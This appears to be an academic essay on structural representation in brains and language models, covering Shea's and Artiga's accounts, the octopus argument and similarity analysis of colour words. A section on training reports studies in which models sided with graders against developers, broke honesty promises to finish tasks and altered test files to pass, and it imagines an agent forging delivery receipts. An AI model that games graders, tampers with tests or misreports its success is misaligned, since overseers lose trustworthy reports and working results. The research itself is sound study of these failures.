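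The vervets' alarm calls are not organised, because no orderly relation between the calls for eagles, leopards and snakes matches a relation between the dangers. The species could have had one call or thirteen, each with its own mechanism. Paul Revere's lantern signals were not organised either. One lantern meant that the British army was coming by land and two meant by sea, but the numerical relation between the signals did not match a relation between the routes. If a brighter lantern had meant a larger army, the signals would have been organised.

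Organisation lets a single mechanism handle every distance, including one that no bee has danced before, and it means that a small error in the dance sends the other bees only slightly off course. But bees respond to each dance on its own and, as far as anyone knows, never compare two dances to work out how far apart two patches of flowers are. The relation between dances therefore represents nothing, even though it matches a relation between places.

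A system can compute with organised signals without those signals forming a structural representation. Suppose two neurons fire at rates that represent the numbers of objects in two groups, and a third neuron fires at the sum of their rates, which represents the total. Similar rates represent similar numbers, but the circuit just adds the two rates and does not use any relation between them to represent a relation between the groups.

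| System | Do similar signals have similar contents? | Does a relation between signals represent a relation between things? |
|---|---|---|
| Vervet calls | no | no |
| Revere's lanterns | no | no |
| Bee dances | yes | no |
| Neurons that add | yes | no |
| Rat place cells | yes | yes |

The distinction limits what a probe can establish. Suppose a layer's activations shift steadily in one direction as the city named in the input gets further north. A probe could read latitudes from the layer, but this would show only that the activations form an organised family, whose members occur on different occasions, as the bees' dances do. To have a structural representation, the network would have to use a relation between two such activations while processing a single input, for instance by subtracting one from the other to determine which of two cities is further north.

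Sensitivity to a relation between vehicles isn't enough either. Our eyes turn inwards more when they focus on a near object than on a distant one. Shea imagines a brain state that represents the angle of each eye, and a later process that uses the difference between the two states to guide a reaching hand. This process is sensitive to a relation between vehicles, but that relation represents the object's distance, not a relation between the eye angles that the two states represent. Units in neural networks add and subtract activations all the time, so most of their sensitivity to relations could be of this kind.

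### Shea's evidential test

Shea offers a rough test for finding the correspondence that a system exploits. The test is to consider, for each exploitable correspondence, how the system would fare if that correspondence held more or less accurately. The best candidate is the one where greater accuracy would most increase the chance of performing the task functions, and less accuracy would most reduce it. An exploited correspondence need only hold approximately, so its accuracy can usually be varied in both directions.

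Shea applies the test to a 2016 experiment by Constantinescu and colleagues. People learned to transform one outline of a bird into another by adjusting the lengths of its neck and legs. Brain scans suggested that distances between patterns of activity matched differences between the birds, but those differences can be measured in several ways. People would do somewhat better at the task if the patterns matched leg length alone more accurately, better still if they matched neck and leg length together more accurately, and almost no better if they matched the overall size of the picture more accurately. The test therefore favours the two-dimensional space of neck and leg length. Shea admits that in other cases the test may be indeterminate or of little practical use.

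Artiga uses a similar test to separate relations from individual vehicles. The experimenter changes the relation between the vehicles but keeps each vehicle matched to its own condition in the world. In the rat example, suppose someone could strengthen the link between the cells for C and F, which are on opposite sides of a wall. The chain from the nest through C to F would now take only two steps, and the rat would set off towards the wall. Each cell would still fire in its own place as the rat walked about, so the rat's mistake would be evidence that it had been using the relation.

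Being this selective is harder in an artificial network, because moving one activation pattern closer to another usually changes how later layers respond to that pattern on its own. If performance falls, the experiment may have shown only that the network uses the individual pattern, which would also be true of a detector.

### Are detectors structural representations?

Several critics argue that detectors meet the conditions anyway. Morgan begins with measurement. A fruit fly has neurons whose activity rises with the temperature and which help it avoid heat. Relations between levels of activity match relations between temperatures, and the fly depends on the neurons going along with the temperature. Even a detector with two states has a simple structure of this kind. An oil light on a dashboard distinguishes fewer conditions than a fuel gauge, but Morgan sees no reason to call only the gauge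 a measuring instrument, and concludes, "Receptors just are structural representations." ("Receptor" is the critics' word for a detector.)

Morgan's strongest example is the circadian clock, a biochemical cycle of about 24 hours that daylight keeps in step with the Earth's rotation. Gallistel counts it as a structural representation because the cycle matches the alternation of day and night and guides behaviour that depends on the time. The clock also counts as a detector, because evolution selected it for correlating with day and night. Plants have such clocks too, so Morgan accepts that structural representations may be representations but denies that they are especially mental.

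Facchin draws the opposite conclusion from a similar premise. Since detectors are only links in a causal chain, and some of them meet all four of Gładziejewski's conditions, meeting these conditions can't be enough to make something a representation. Facchin cites the philosophers Nirshberg and Shapiro as agreeing that either detectors and structural representations both count as representations or neither does.

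To show that detectors exploit a similarity, Facchin considers the order of the thermostat strip's states in time rather than the strip's lengths. If the room goes from cold to mild to hot, the strip must go through the corresponding states in the same order and at the same intervals. Otherwise it will be in the wrong state at some moment and the heater will do the wrong thing. Facchin infers that every system with a detector is sensitive to at least these relations in time. He says the same of vervets, which would soon die if their calls came in a different order from their predators.

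This inference seems mistaken. When the strip is in the wrong state, the heater fails because of that one state, and nothing in the thermostat compares it with an earlier one. Likewise, a vervet that hears the eagle call looks up regardless of which call came before. An experimenter also couldn't change the order of the thermostat's states while keeping each state correct at its own time, because the correct states at the correct times already fix the order. The argument shows only that the order matches whenever detection succeeds, not that the system responds to the order.

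Facchin's modified smoke alarm is harder to dismiss. Suppose fires in a building also give off a heavy toxic smoke that stays near the floor, where the ceiling alarm cannot detect it. An engineer adds a capacitor, which stores electric charge. It charges while the alarm detects a fire, so a longer fire leaves both more charge and more heavy smoke. Once the fire is out, the draining charge keeps the alarm ringing while the ventilation clears the smoke. To correct false alarms, the engineer also adds a timer that cuts the alarm off unless a heat sensor confirms the fire. The capacitor's charge rises and falls with the amount of heavy smoke, guides the alarm's behaviour, works without contact with the smoke and is open to correction, yet it is hard to see the capacitor as anything more than a battery.

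Once the fire is out, the capacitor receives no signal about how much smoke remains. The alarm stops on time only because the charge drains about as fast as the smoke clears, just as Cummins's car turns on time only because the slot bends where the track does. Anyone who says that the car exploits a correspondence but the capacitor doesn't needs a reason to treat them differently. One possible reason is that the alarm responds only to whether any charge is left, whereas the car's steering depends on many positions along the slot. But this looks like a difference of degree, and a circadian clock, which keeps time on its own between one dawn and the next, would fall somewhere in between.

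### Artiga's five definitions

Artiga thinks critics and defenders of structural representation often misunderstand each other because they mean different things by "using" a structure. Artiga distinguishes five definitions, each more demanding than the one before.

The weakest definition of use requires only that a correspondence help explain how the system uses its vehicles. Some crickets have a hearing cell that fires about 50 times faster when it picks up the ultrasound of a hunting bat. The ultrasound has about 20,000 times the frequency of ordinary background noise, so a relation between the cell's two states matches a relation between two conditions in the world. This match helps explain why the cell is on at the right times. Detectors therefore satisfy this definition, and the critics are right about it.

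Next, Artiga requires the system to use the relation between vehicles as well as the vehicles themselves. The cricket fails this requirement, because if an injection made the cell fire 100 times faster instead of 50, but still only when there was ultrasound, the cricket would escape just as often. Even a layout that looks like a map may fail. In the first visual area of the brain, neighbouring cells respond to neighbouring points in the scene, but one hypothesis is that this arrangement only saves energy by keeping the connections short. If so, moving the cells without changing what they connect to would not affect vision.

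Learning by association satisfies this second definition. A bee that links yellow with nectar benefits because the link between its inner states matches a real connection between yellow flowers and food. Artiga imagines a child who paints all the flowers in a garden pink, so that the bees there learn to link pink with nectar and do badly once the paint is gone. But a learned association may be just two connected detectors, which is much less than the inner map that defenders have in mind.

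The third definition, Shea's, adds relation-sensitivity, which means that some component must respond to the relation between the vehicles. Artiga's example is a hypothesis about how the brain, which processes colour and shape in different areas, keeps track of which colour belongs to which shape. On this hypothesis, the cells for "yellow" and "round" fire in synchrony when a single object is both yellow and round, and other cells detect the synchrony. Recordings from a macaque fit this idea. Two cells fired in synchrony when one bar crossed the parts of the visual field that both responded to, but not when two separate bars did. The role of such synchrony in the brain is still uncertain.

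Synchrony always represents that two features belong to the same object. The fourth definition requires a richer structure, on which the system performs several mathematical operations. For example, many animals find their way back to food by storing a kind of snapshot of the view from where they found it. They compare the snapshot with what they see now and move so as to reduce the difference. The size of the difference stands in for the remaining distance, and models of how bees calculate this difference involve averaging, subtracting and taking ratios.

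The fifth definition adds offline use. The rat's place cells satisfy it, assuming that the rat does compare routes before it sets off.

Artiga doubts that any of the five picks out a distinctive kind of representation that represents because it exploits a structure. The first two include detectors or pairs of them. The others exclude simple detectors, but the features they add may fully explain why the remaining systems count as representing. We have independent reasons to think that a system represents something if it can plan around things that are absent. Since detectors also depend on correspondences in a broad sense, perhaps the rat's map is such a clear case of representation because the rat can use it offline, and not because it has the same structure as the surroundings. A system can also have the added features without exploiting a structure. A circadian clock can keep time for days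 without daylight, so even a detector can work offline, and a system could perform many operations on its vehicles without using any relation between them.

Facchin thinks the term covers even more than this, and reads Artiga's definitions as finer and finer versions of a single conception. In another conception, which goes back to Cummins's early work, a system's states follow from one another in the same way as the states of what it represents. For example, a shop's computer might compute the remaining stock o = f(i, s) from the stock s and the sales i, so that its transitions mirror the changes in stock on the shelves.

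These doubts count against treating "structural representation" as the name of one natural kind. They do less damage to the individual conditions, which an experimenter can test separately. For a network trained on Othello moves, each definition would require the following, in addition to a correspondence and whatever the earlier definitions require:

1. For the network to use the vehicles, changing the activation for one square must change the predicted moves in the way that changing the disc on that square would.
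2. For it to use the relations, weakening the match between a relation among the activations and a relation among the squares, such as being in line, must make the predictions worse even though each activation still goes with the state of its own square.
3. For relation-sensitivity, some later component must respond to the relation between the activations, and do so in the same way for different pairs of squares.
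4. For a rich structure, the network must perform several different operations on the activations, such as ordering and subtracting them.
5. For offline use, the network must use the activations to work out something about a position other than the current one, such as the position after a move it has not made, and interfering with them must change the move it favours.

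## What settles which domain a structure represents?

Even if a network met all five of Artiga's definitions of use, it could still be unclear which domain its structure represents. Relations among activations usually match several domains, and an experiment that weakens the match with one domain tends to weaken the match with the others too.

### One structure, several domains

Suppose that a language model's activations for four cities lie along a line in activation space, in the order Cairo, Rome, Paris, Oslo. The relation "is further along the line than" matches both "is further north than" and "has colder winters than". Suppose it also matches a relation between words, "comes up more often in sentences about snow than". Adding Reykjavik would separate latitude from winter cold, because Reykjavik is further north than Oslo but has milder winters. It might not separate winter cold from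 word use, because people tend to mention snow when writing about snowy places.

Newman's objection relied on relations that someone constructs to make the structures match. These three relations are ordinary, and a simple probe might recover any of them from the activations. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (Goldstein and Levinstein, 2026) gives the example of a photograph of an identical twin, which resembles both twins equally well but represents only one.

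On Cummins's theory, the line of activations represents anything that shares its structure, so its content includes latitude, winters and words about snow. The system's use of the line determines its target. For example, the slotted card in Cummins's driverless car fits every track with the same bends, but once someone puts the car on one of those tracks, that track is the target. Cummins keeps use out of content because, if using a structure to deal with something made that thing its content, content and target would always agree and no representation could be wrong.

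The drawback is that content explains very little. If the line represents all three domains equally, knowing its content does not tell us why the model gets questions about geography right. The theory also needs something else to fix the targets, because although a programmer decided which position each step of the chess program is supposed to work out, nobody decides what a line of activations in a trained network is supposed to be about.

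### How a task narrows the choice

According to Shea, the outcomes that selection or learning has stabilised determine a system's task, and the task narrows down what its structures represent. A structure can still misrepresent, because present circumstances can differ from those in which the outcomes were stabilised.

Williams uses food to illustrate the stabilising processes. Natural selection favours animals that find food. An animal that finds food also lives longer, so its habits persist. Learning from feedback strengthens whatever behaviour led to the food. In each case the outcome helps explain why the behaviour persists, which makes the outcome a success rather than an accident.

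Frogs snap at little black flying things. Snapping helped frogs in the past because the things they caught were flies, or at least nutritious, not because they were little and black. The task is therefore to catch food, and a frog that catches a drifting seed has failed.

Philosophers who appeal to selection do not all agree on what it implies about content. Karen Neander, whose work on toads Goldstein and Levinstein summarise, holds that the toad's perceptual states represent small, dark, moving objects, because responding to such objects made toads better hunters. Even on Shea's approach, it is hard to choose between "fly" and "nutritious object", since flies helped frogs by being nutritious. Shea accepts some indeterminacy of this kind. He aims for an appropriate amount of determinacy, which may not be much in a simple animal.

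In Othello, a network's task can settle which square an activation stands for. Rotating the board 180 degrees leaves the starting position unchanged and moves square D3 to E6, so a structure that matches the board also matches the rotated board. The relations among the network's activations therefore do not determine whether a given activation stands for D3 or E6. The task determines this, because the network has to give the D3 token a high probability when D3 is the likely move. It is much less clear whether the task makes the activation stand for a square on a board or for a pattern in lists of moves.

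### A system that deals only in text

The linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller raised a similar question about language models in 2020, with a thought experiment about an octopus. Two English speakers, A and B, are stranded on separate islands and talk by telegraph through an underwater cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English, but it is good at detecting patterns and gradually learns which signals tend to follow which. One day it breaks the connection and starts answering A in B's place.

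The octopus can handle small talk, but it has never encountered coconuts, so it cannot connect the signal with them when A mentions them. If A invents a catapult and wants to discuss it, Bender and Koller expect the octopus to be lost. They conclude that a system trained only on the form of language cannot learn its meaning. Their subject is language understanding, but Williams points out that the same doubt applies to whether a model's internal states can represent anything except text.

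Williams argues that a text-only model's lack of contact with the world remains a problem for a structural account. The account seems to avoid the problem, because a map can match a place without being in contact with it. But a correspondence has to explain the model's success at its task, and the model's inputs and outputs are all text. Patterns in how people use "navy" and "turquoise" also match relations between the colours. A model could succeed because its activations match these patterns of use, in which case their match with the colours would be a side effect.

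Goldstein and Levinstein reply that text connects a model with the world, because cats cause people to write about cats and this writing shapes the model's activations. A representation also doesn't have to be caused by the thing it represents. A barometer can represent a coming storm because falling pressure causes both the reading and the storm. These replies address the complaint that text-only models have no link to the world, but they don't settle which domain the model's structure represents. A causal chain that runs from cats through sentences to activations connects the activations with both cats and sentences. Williams notes that the link to cats is also loose, since people often write about things that are absent, past or imaginary.

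Goldstein and Levinstein's more interesting reply is that a sufficiently capable octopus could form hypotheses about what lies behind the signals, much as scientists do about things too small to see. They have no firm view about whether the octopus represents the catapult, and they acknowledge that there is little direct evidence of language models forming explicit hypotheses. Still, the octopus argument depends on the assumption that the best way to predict text never involves working out what the text is about, which only an investigation of real systems could establish.

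### When the capital moves

Williams takes an example from a 2024 experiment by Jack Merullo, Carsten Eickhoff and Ellie Pavlick. They gave language models a question about the capital of France with its answer, followed by a question about the capital of Poland. At certain layers the network added a vector, a list of numbers, to its activations, which changed the output from "Poland" to "Warsaw". When the researchers added the same vector while a model was processing other countries, it often moved the output from "China" towards "Beijing" or from "Somalia" towards "Mogadishu", though it had no effect in 37 per cent of cases.

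If the network relies on a constant offset between countries and capitals, it may be sensitive to a relation between activations, as Shea requires. But the offset matches both the relation between a country and its capital and a pattern in which people write certain pairs of names together.

To separate the two tasks, Williams imagines that Poland moves its capital from Warsaw to Kraków. The news has hardly spread, so most people still complete "the capital city of Poland is" with "Warsaw". The model has not been retrained, so it also still answers "Warsaw". This answer is now wrong if the model's task is to name the capital, but right if its task is to predict the next token, because people are still most likely to write "Warsaw".

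Williams chooses between these descriptions by looking at what drove the training. For a model trained only on next-token prediction, we can see this in the formula that the training minimises. Suppose that 95 per cent of texts continue the sentence with "Warsaw" and 5 per cent with "Kraków", and let p be the probability that the model gives to "Warsaw", with the rest going to "Kraków". The average penalty is

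L(p) = −0.95 log p − 0.05 log(1 − p)

Setting the derivative to zero gives 0.95/p = 0.05/(1 − p), so the penalty is lowest at p = 0.95. The calculation does not include the location of the Polish government, so training would push the model towards the same answer even if the 95 per cent were all mistaken. Williams concludes that this kind of training stabilises probable continuations, and true ones only as a by-product.

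This conclusion concerns the whole system's task, but parts of a system can have narrower jobs. To predict what someone who is bad at geography would write, a model might first retrieve the true capital and then adjust the answer away from it. Goldstein and Levinstein similarly argue that some grasp of physics would help a model predict the words of a physics textbook, so training on words could select for states that track the world. Williams agrees this could happen but thinks a model could also go straight from one set of words to another, and proposes an intervention experiment to find out which happens. A text predictor's success with "Warsaw" therefore doesn't establish that everything inside it is about text.

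### Facts or approval?

Developers usually train a chatbot further after it has learned to predict text. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, reviewers compare pairs of responses, often with instructions to prefer those that are helpful, honest and harmless. The developers train a separate network, the reward model, to predict the reviewers' preferences, then adjust the chatbot so that its responses score higher on that model. Williams argues that this changes the task, because reviewers reject false answers for being false and the training now makes such answers less likely for that reason. If Poland's capital moved to Kraków, for example, "Warsaw" would become a wrong answer to the question of what the capital is.

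Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, also give human feedback a central role. They distinguish five senses of "grounding" and argue that only referential grounding, the connection between an internal state and the thing it refers to, answers the octopus argument. As Millière and Buckner (2026) explain in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, the view requires an internal state to carry information about something in the world and to have been selected for doing so. Text provides the information indirectly, and tuning on human preferences provides the selection because it favours states that contribute to factually accurate answers. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’*, agrees that reference is the relevant notion but considers the problem unsolved.

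However, the reviewer's preference enters the training signal, and the fact does not. A reviewer who has missed the news from Poland will prefer "Warsaw", and the training will reinforce it. This is the same reasoning that Williams applied to text prediction, where a falsehood that everyone writes goes unpunished. It suggests that human feedback moves the target from text to approval:

| What the training has stabilised | "Warsaw" after the move | "Kraków" after the move |
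|---|---|---|
| Continuing as most people would | success | failure |
| Answering truly | failure | success |
| Winning approval from reviewers who have missed the news | success | failure |
| Winning approval from reviewers who have heard it | failure | success |

A defender of Williams could answer that truth still matters because it is often why reviewers approve. A careful reviewer looks up the capital, so the fact causes the approval, which causes the reinforcement. But if the causes of the approval count, the causes of the training text should count for text prediction too, and people wrote "Warsaw" because Warsaw was the capital. It is hard to find a principle that lets the facts behind a reviewer's judgement determine the task but excludes the facts behind an author's sentence.

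Human feedback still differs in degree from text prediction, because reviewers can mark down a misconception that is common in text, while text prediction reproduces it. Human feedback therefore separates truth from popularity wherever reviewers know better than the average author. But a model trained on this feedback could do well by simulating its reviewers' opinions, since the feedback depends on what they think is true.

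In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI tested whether training of this general kind makes a model follow its grader when the grader rewards something different from what the developers want. They used checkpoints (saved copies of the model) from a reinforcement learning run for OpenAI's o3 that focused on capabilities and included no safety training.

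The researchers made two versions of each checkpoint by training it further on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles. In one version the documents described a grader that prefers one style of code and a company leadership that prefers the opposite. In the other version they swapped the preferences. If G is the grader, D is the leadership, f is a feature of the code and ¬f is its opposite, the measure is

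R(G prefers f, D prefers ¬f) − R(G prefers ¬f, D prefers f)

where R is how often the model's code has the feature. A positive result means that the model sides with the grader. The conflict is essential to the design. In earlier trials with only one party's preference, models inferred that the other parties wanted the same thing, so their behaviour did not reveal whom they were following. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the tendency to side with the grader rose during the run. Conflicts between the other parties, such as users and leadership, produced much less change.

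The researchers also used documents about honesty. In the test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool and then could finish its task only by breaking the promise. The percentages show how often it did so:

| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants finishing | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
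| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late checkpoint's honesty depended heavily on what it had learned about the grader. This supports the approval reading, because the model increasingly followed the grader's rewards where they differed from developers' intentions. The support is indirect because the grader in the documents was an automatic program that scores code, while Williams's claim concerns human reviewers who judge answers. The results also come from a single training run, and Højmark and colleagues cannot rule out that the added documents changed the models in unintended ways. A closer test of Williams's claim would use the same design with facts in place of coding style. One version of a chatbot would learn that graders reward outdated answers while users want current ones, and the other would learn the reverse.

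Even a model that seeks approval needs to represent more than approval. Knowing what is in an atlas helps it please a reviewer who checks one. If the reviewer doesn't check, the model might represent Kraków as Poland's capital and the reviewer as believing it is Warsaw. Its answer would aim at approval, but one of the structures behind the answer would still have Polish geography as its target. So the approval reading casts doubt on the claim that human feedback makes a chatbot's answers aim at truth, but not on the claim that chatbots represent the world.

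### Automatic checks, images and actions

Developers now also train models on tasks that a program can check, such as writing code that has to pass a set of tests. Code that crashes gets a lower score even if every programmer would have expected it to work. For mathematics and programming, this ties the task more closely to the facts than human feedback does.

However, training ties a structure to a domain only as closely as the check on the model's answers allows. If Poland moved its capital, a program that marked answers against an old key would still reward "Warsaw". Højmark and colleagues examined two models that the AI safety organisation Redwood Research had trained on coding tasks scored by tests. Both had learned to alter the test files instead of solving the problems, so training had stabilised passing the tests rather than writing correct code. Both also sided with the grader more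 than the original models did. On one feature of coding style, the average gap in the grader's favour rose from 33 to 86 percentage points for a model based on OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, and from 2 to 15 for one based on Kimi K2.5.

Some networks appear to have internal states that are about grading. Højmark and colleagues cite an Anthropic report on its model Claude Fable 5, in which probes found different activations for environments that were easier and harder to exploit for reward. When researchers pushed the activations away from the pattern associated with the grader, the model's behaviour changed and its training reward fell. This is evidence that the model uses these states, and it would be odd to describe them as being about text.

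Images are often proposed as a solution to the octopus's problem. Goldstein and Levinstein consider the challenge fragile because a model that takes in pictures as well as words has a form of sensory contact that a text-only model lacks. Coelho Mollo and Millière give this less weight, arguing that images and bodies are neither necessary nor sufficient for reference. A history-based account supports their claim that images are not sufficient. Developers can train a model to predict whether a picture and a caption belong together. If most pictures captioned "death cap" showed a harmless mushroom, the model would succeed by repeating the mistake. The pictures would give it better information about mushrooms, but the training would still reward agreement with the people who wrote the captions.

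Acting on the world can change what counts as success. Suppose a delivery agent learns from whether its parcels arrive, and the Polish government, including parliament, has moved to Kraków. If the agent sends parliament's parcels to Warsaw, it fails, whatever people write or its developers think. Goldstein and Levinstein point to a Google system that joins a language model to a robot arm and can pick out a bag of crisps on request. On Shea's account, though, attaching an arm to a finished model does not give its existing structures a new history. The results of the model's actions must help stabilise its behaviour. Those results also have to reach the training process through some signal, such as delivery receipts, which an agent could learn to forge.

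Many current models go through several of these kinds of training in succession, which makes it less likely that a structure represents a single domain. Text prediction may have produced the line through Cairo, Rome, Paris and Oslo because it helped predict sentences about snow. Human feedback may then have preserved the line because reviewers liked correct answers about geography, and agent training may have preserved it because it helped the model get parcels delivered. The line is about places if only the most recent selection counts, but if the whole history counts, it may be partly about places and partly about words, with no further fact to settle which it represents when the two conflict.

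## What can comparisons of similarity patterns show?

Some researchers look for structure in a network without training a probe. They measure how far apart the network's activations are for each pair of items, such as Cairo and Oslo, and check whether these distances match some difference between the items. A good match is evidence of a structural correspondence, but more than one domain may fit the same distances.

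### A resemblance between resemblances

The psychologists Roger Shepard and Susan Chipman argued in 1970 that an inner state need not look like the thing it represents. The state for a square doesn't have to be square, but it should be more like the state for a rectangle than like the state for a flash of green. They asked people to judge how similar the shapes of 15 American states were, once from the names alone and once from outlines, and the two sets of judgements largely agreed. This kind of match is a second-order resemblance, because the similarities among the inner states match the similarities among the things they represent.

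The philosopher Paul Churchland applied a similar idea to brains. He treated a pattern of activity across neurons as a point in an activation space, and proposed comparing two people's representations of an object by comparing the positions of their points. *Some pitfalls of measuring representational similarity using representational similarity analysis* recounts the dispute that followed. Jerry Fodor and Ernie Lepore objected that no two brains have the same number of neurons or the same connections, so positions in one space mean nothing in the other. In 2000, Aarre Laakso and Garrison Cottrell avoided this problem by comparing the distances between points within each space. They found that neural networks with different input codes and different numbers of units still arranged the same items in similar ways.

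Churchland thought this answered the objection. Fodor and Lepore replied that two identical arrangements could still mean different things. One person might place dogs at "small" on an axis for size and "medium" on an axis for speed. Another might place them at the same points on axes for usefulness and furriness. The two people would represent dogs differently, even though dogs have the same position in both spaces.

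In 2008 Nikolaus Kriegeskorte, Marieke Mur and Peter Bandettini introduced representational similarity analysis (RSA), which neuroscientists and AI researchers now use widely. It has three steps:

1. Present the same items to two systems and record each system's pattern of activity for every item.
2. Within each system, compute how dissimilar the patterns are for every pair of items, and put the results in a table.
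3. Correlate the two tables.

The method doesn't require matching units between the two systems, so it can compare a brain with a computer program. A table of known differences between the items can also replace one of the systems.

### Four towns in a valley

Suppose that settlers moving up a straight valley founded towns A, B, C and D at 0, 1, 3 and 7 km from its mouth, in years 0, 10, 30 and 70. Suppose also that a one-unit layer of a network has activations of 0.0, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.7 when the network processes the towns' names.

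| Pair | Distance between towns (km) | Time between foundings (years) | Distance between activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B | 1 | 10 | 0.1 |
| A, C | 3 | 30 | 0.3 |
| A, D | 7 | 70 | 0.7 |
| B, C | 2 | 20 | 0.2 |
| B, D | 6 | 60 | 0.6 |
| C, D | 4 | 40 | 0.4 |

The last three columns are multiples of one another, so the layer gets a perfect score of 1 both for the towns' locations and for their founding dates. More towns would help distinguish the two only if their founding dates didn't fit the pattern of ten years per kilometre.

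A mirror image of the layer, with activations of 0.7, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.0, also gets a perfect score, because reversing a line leaves every distance on it unchanged. So the match could at most support contents about distance, such as "A is close to B", and not contents about direction, such as "B is further up the valley than A". A network needs more than distances to answer questions about direction.

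A perfect score is still informative. Newman's objection relied on the freedom to choose a pairing and a relation after the fact, and RSA restricts both. The inputs determine which activation goes with which town, and the researchers can choose a measure of distance in advance. If the activations for A and B were swapped, giving 0.1, 0.0, 0.3 and 0.7, the layer's score would fall. A common score is Kendall's τ, which checks whether each pair of entries in one table is in the same order as the corresponding pair in the other. It equals the share of these comparisons that agree minus the share that disagree. Six distances give 15 comparisons. With A and B swapped, 13 agree and 2 disagree, so τ is 11/15, or about 0.73.

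### Colours in models that learned from text

In the best-known use of RSA to look for a world model in a language model, Abdou, Kulmizev and colleagues (2021), in *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?*, tested whether a model's activations for colour words match how colours look to people. They used a survey that recorded 51 one-word names for each of 330 colour samples. They gave each of the 18 most common names a position in CIELAB by averaging the samples that people had given that name. CIELAB is a three-dimensional colour space in which distance roughly tracks how different two colours look.

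Abdou and colleagues then recorded activations for the same colour words in sentences built from templates, such as "the skirt is red". Every colour word appeared in the same set of sentences, so differences in context could not have created the similarity pattern. The eighteen words gave 153 pairs to compare. They also trained linear probes to predict each colour's CIELAB position, and measured the probes' selectivity using randomly shuffled colours as the control task.

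| Source of the activations or word vectors | Kendall's τ | Selectivity of the linear probe |
|---|---|---|
| Counts of which words occur together | 0.11 to 0.17 | 0.70 to 0.72 |
| fastText, which gives each word one fixed vector | 0.23 | 0.72 |
| ELECTRA, a language model (best layer) | 0.23 | 0.78 |
| BERT, a language model (best layer) | 0.24 | 0.76 |

When the researchers shuffled the colours before running RSA, the correlations were no longer significant, so the match is unlikely to be an accident. But the match is loose. A τ of 0.24 means that about 62 comparisons in 100 agree, which is far worse than in the example of the valley with two towns in the wrong places. BERT also did hardly better on this measure than fastText, which gives a word the same vector in every sentence. Most of the match therefore seems to come from general patterns in how people use colour words rather than from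 how BERT processes a sentence.

The probes did much better than RSA, probably because a probe can ignore most of the activation space. Abdou and colleagues found that 30 to 40 dimensions were enough to explain about 70 per cent of the variation in the colours' positions. RSA compares whole activations, so everything else the model encodes about a word also affects the distances.

Patterns of word use helped to predict which colours matched best. Colour words that often occur in fixed phrases, such as "Red Army" and "Black Death", matched less well, while those that modify a wide range of nouns matched better. This could mean that the activations are about word use. But when people describe many kinds of objects by colour, they also give a model better evidence of what the colours are like, so the finding is also consistent with the activations being about colours.

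The match between a model's activations and colour space is weaker for less ordinary colour names. *Perceptual Structure in the Absence of Grounding for LLMs* (Loyola, Marrese-Taylor and Hoyos-Idobro, 2023) used almost a million names that visitors to a website had invented, such as "mathematically perfect purple". The match was low overall and fell as the names became more subjective. Yet the same models were surprisingly good at choosing the right comparative for two names, such as *darker* for "rotten meat red" compared with "ripe red pepper", and subjective names made little difference. This suggests that the models compare colours in some way that doesn't depend on their activations matching colour space.

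The team returned to the question with six newer models in Loyola, Marrese-Taylor and Hoyos-Idrobo (2026), *Probing the Geometry of Color Representations in Multilingual Language Models*. They used centred kernel alignment (CKA), a relative of RSA that compares tables of similarities and has a maximum of 1. On samples of 122 English descriptions, CKA for the five text-only models peaked at 0.20 to 0.26 and fell to between 0.08 and 0.17 by the last layer. Three of the five peaked at layer zero, which holds the word vectors that a network starts from, so processing the description weakened the match in those models. Peaks were three to four times as high for descriptions that contained a basic colour word, such as "bright red", as for descriptions without one, such as "dull teal".

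The researchers also compared similarity patterns for the same colours across languages and found an average alignment of 0.56 to 0.71 at layer zero, well above the match with CIELAB colour space. They conclude that text-only models learn a shared geometry of colour language, not of colour perception. The low match with CIELAB supports this conclusion, but the agreement between languages does not, because speakers of different languages see the same colours and could pass on the same perceptual pattern.

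The paper also reports that a layer's match with colour space predicts how well a probe can sort colours. In one model, the correlation across layers was 0.70 when the probe separated warm colours from cool ones. However, only 15 of the 120 correlations were statistically significant, and about 6 would be expected by chance. Even a reliable correlation would not show that the model uses the colour information a probe can read.

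Researchers have also applied the method to a model's answers. *Gromov-Wasserstein unsupervised alignment reveals structural correspondences between the color similarity structures* (2023) asked GPT-4 how similar 93 colours were to one another, and the table of its answers looked much like the one from 426 people with typical colour vision. The result shows that GPT-4 can give humanlike judgements, but not whether distances among its activations produce them.

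### Different systems, same distances

A high RSA score can also mislead when the two systems respond to different features of the items. In *Obstacles to inferring mechanistic similarity using Representational Similarity Analysis*, Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues (2022) imagine one system that registers only how shiny objects are and another that registers only their shape. Balloons and light bulbs are similar in shininess and shape, and dogs differ from them in both. If researchers test only such objects, the two systems will have nearly the same table of distances.

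To show that this can happen in practice, they trained one network to sort ordinary photographs into ten categories. They trained another on the same photographs with a single added pixel whose position indicated the category. They placed pixels close together in the image for categories that were close together in the first network's activation space. The second network learned to rely entirely on the pixel. It sorted images perfectly when the pixel was present and did little better than guessing when it was absent. Yet on images with the pixel, the RSA score between the two networks was almost as high as the score between two networks trained on ordinary photographs.

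The score was much lower when the pixel positions did not follow the first network's distances or when the test images lacked the pixel. So the result depended on the test images as well as the networks. Dujmović and colleagues got a similar result with recordings from the macaque inferior temporal cortex, a brain area involved in recognising objects. A network that responded only to an added patch matched the recordings as well as a network trained on natural images did.

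A less carefully arranged confound can have the same effect. In a further experiment, the researchers placed the pixels according to the categories' hierarchy, with animate things in one half of the image and inanimate things in the other, and faces and bodies grouped within the animate half. A network that relied on these pixels then matched recordings from human visual cortex as well as a conventional network did. Many features of real photographs follow such a hierarchy, since cats and dogs are more alike than cats and ships in shape, colour and texture. The experiments make this problem a serious possibility in published results, but they do not show how many have it. For colour words the confound is almost unavoidable, because people tend to use the words for similar colours in similar ways.

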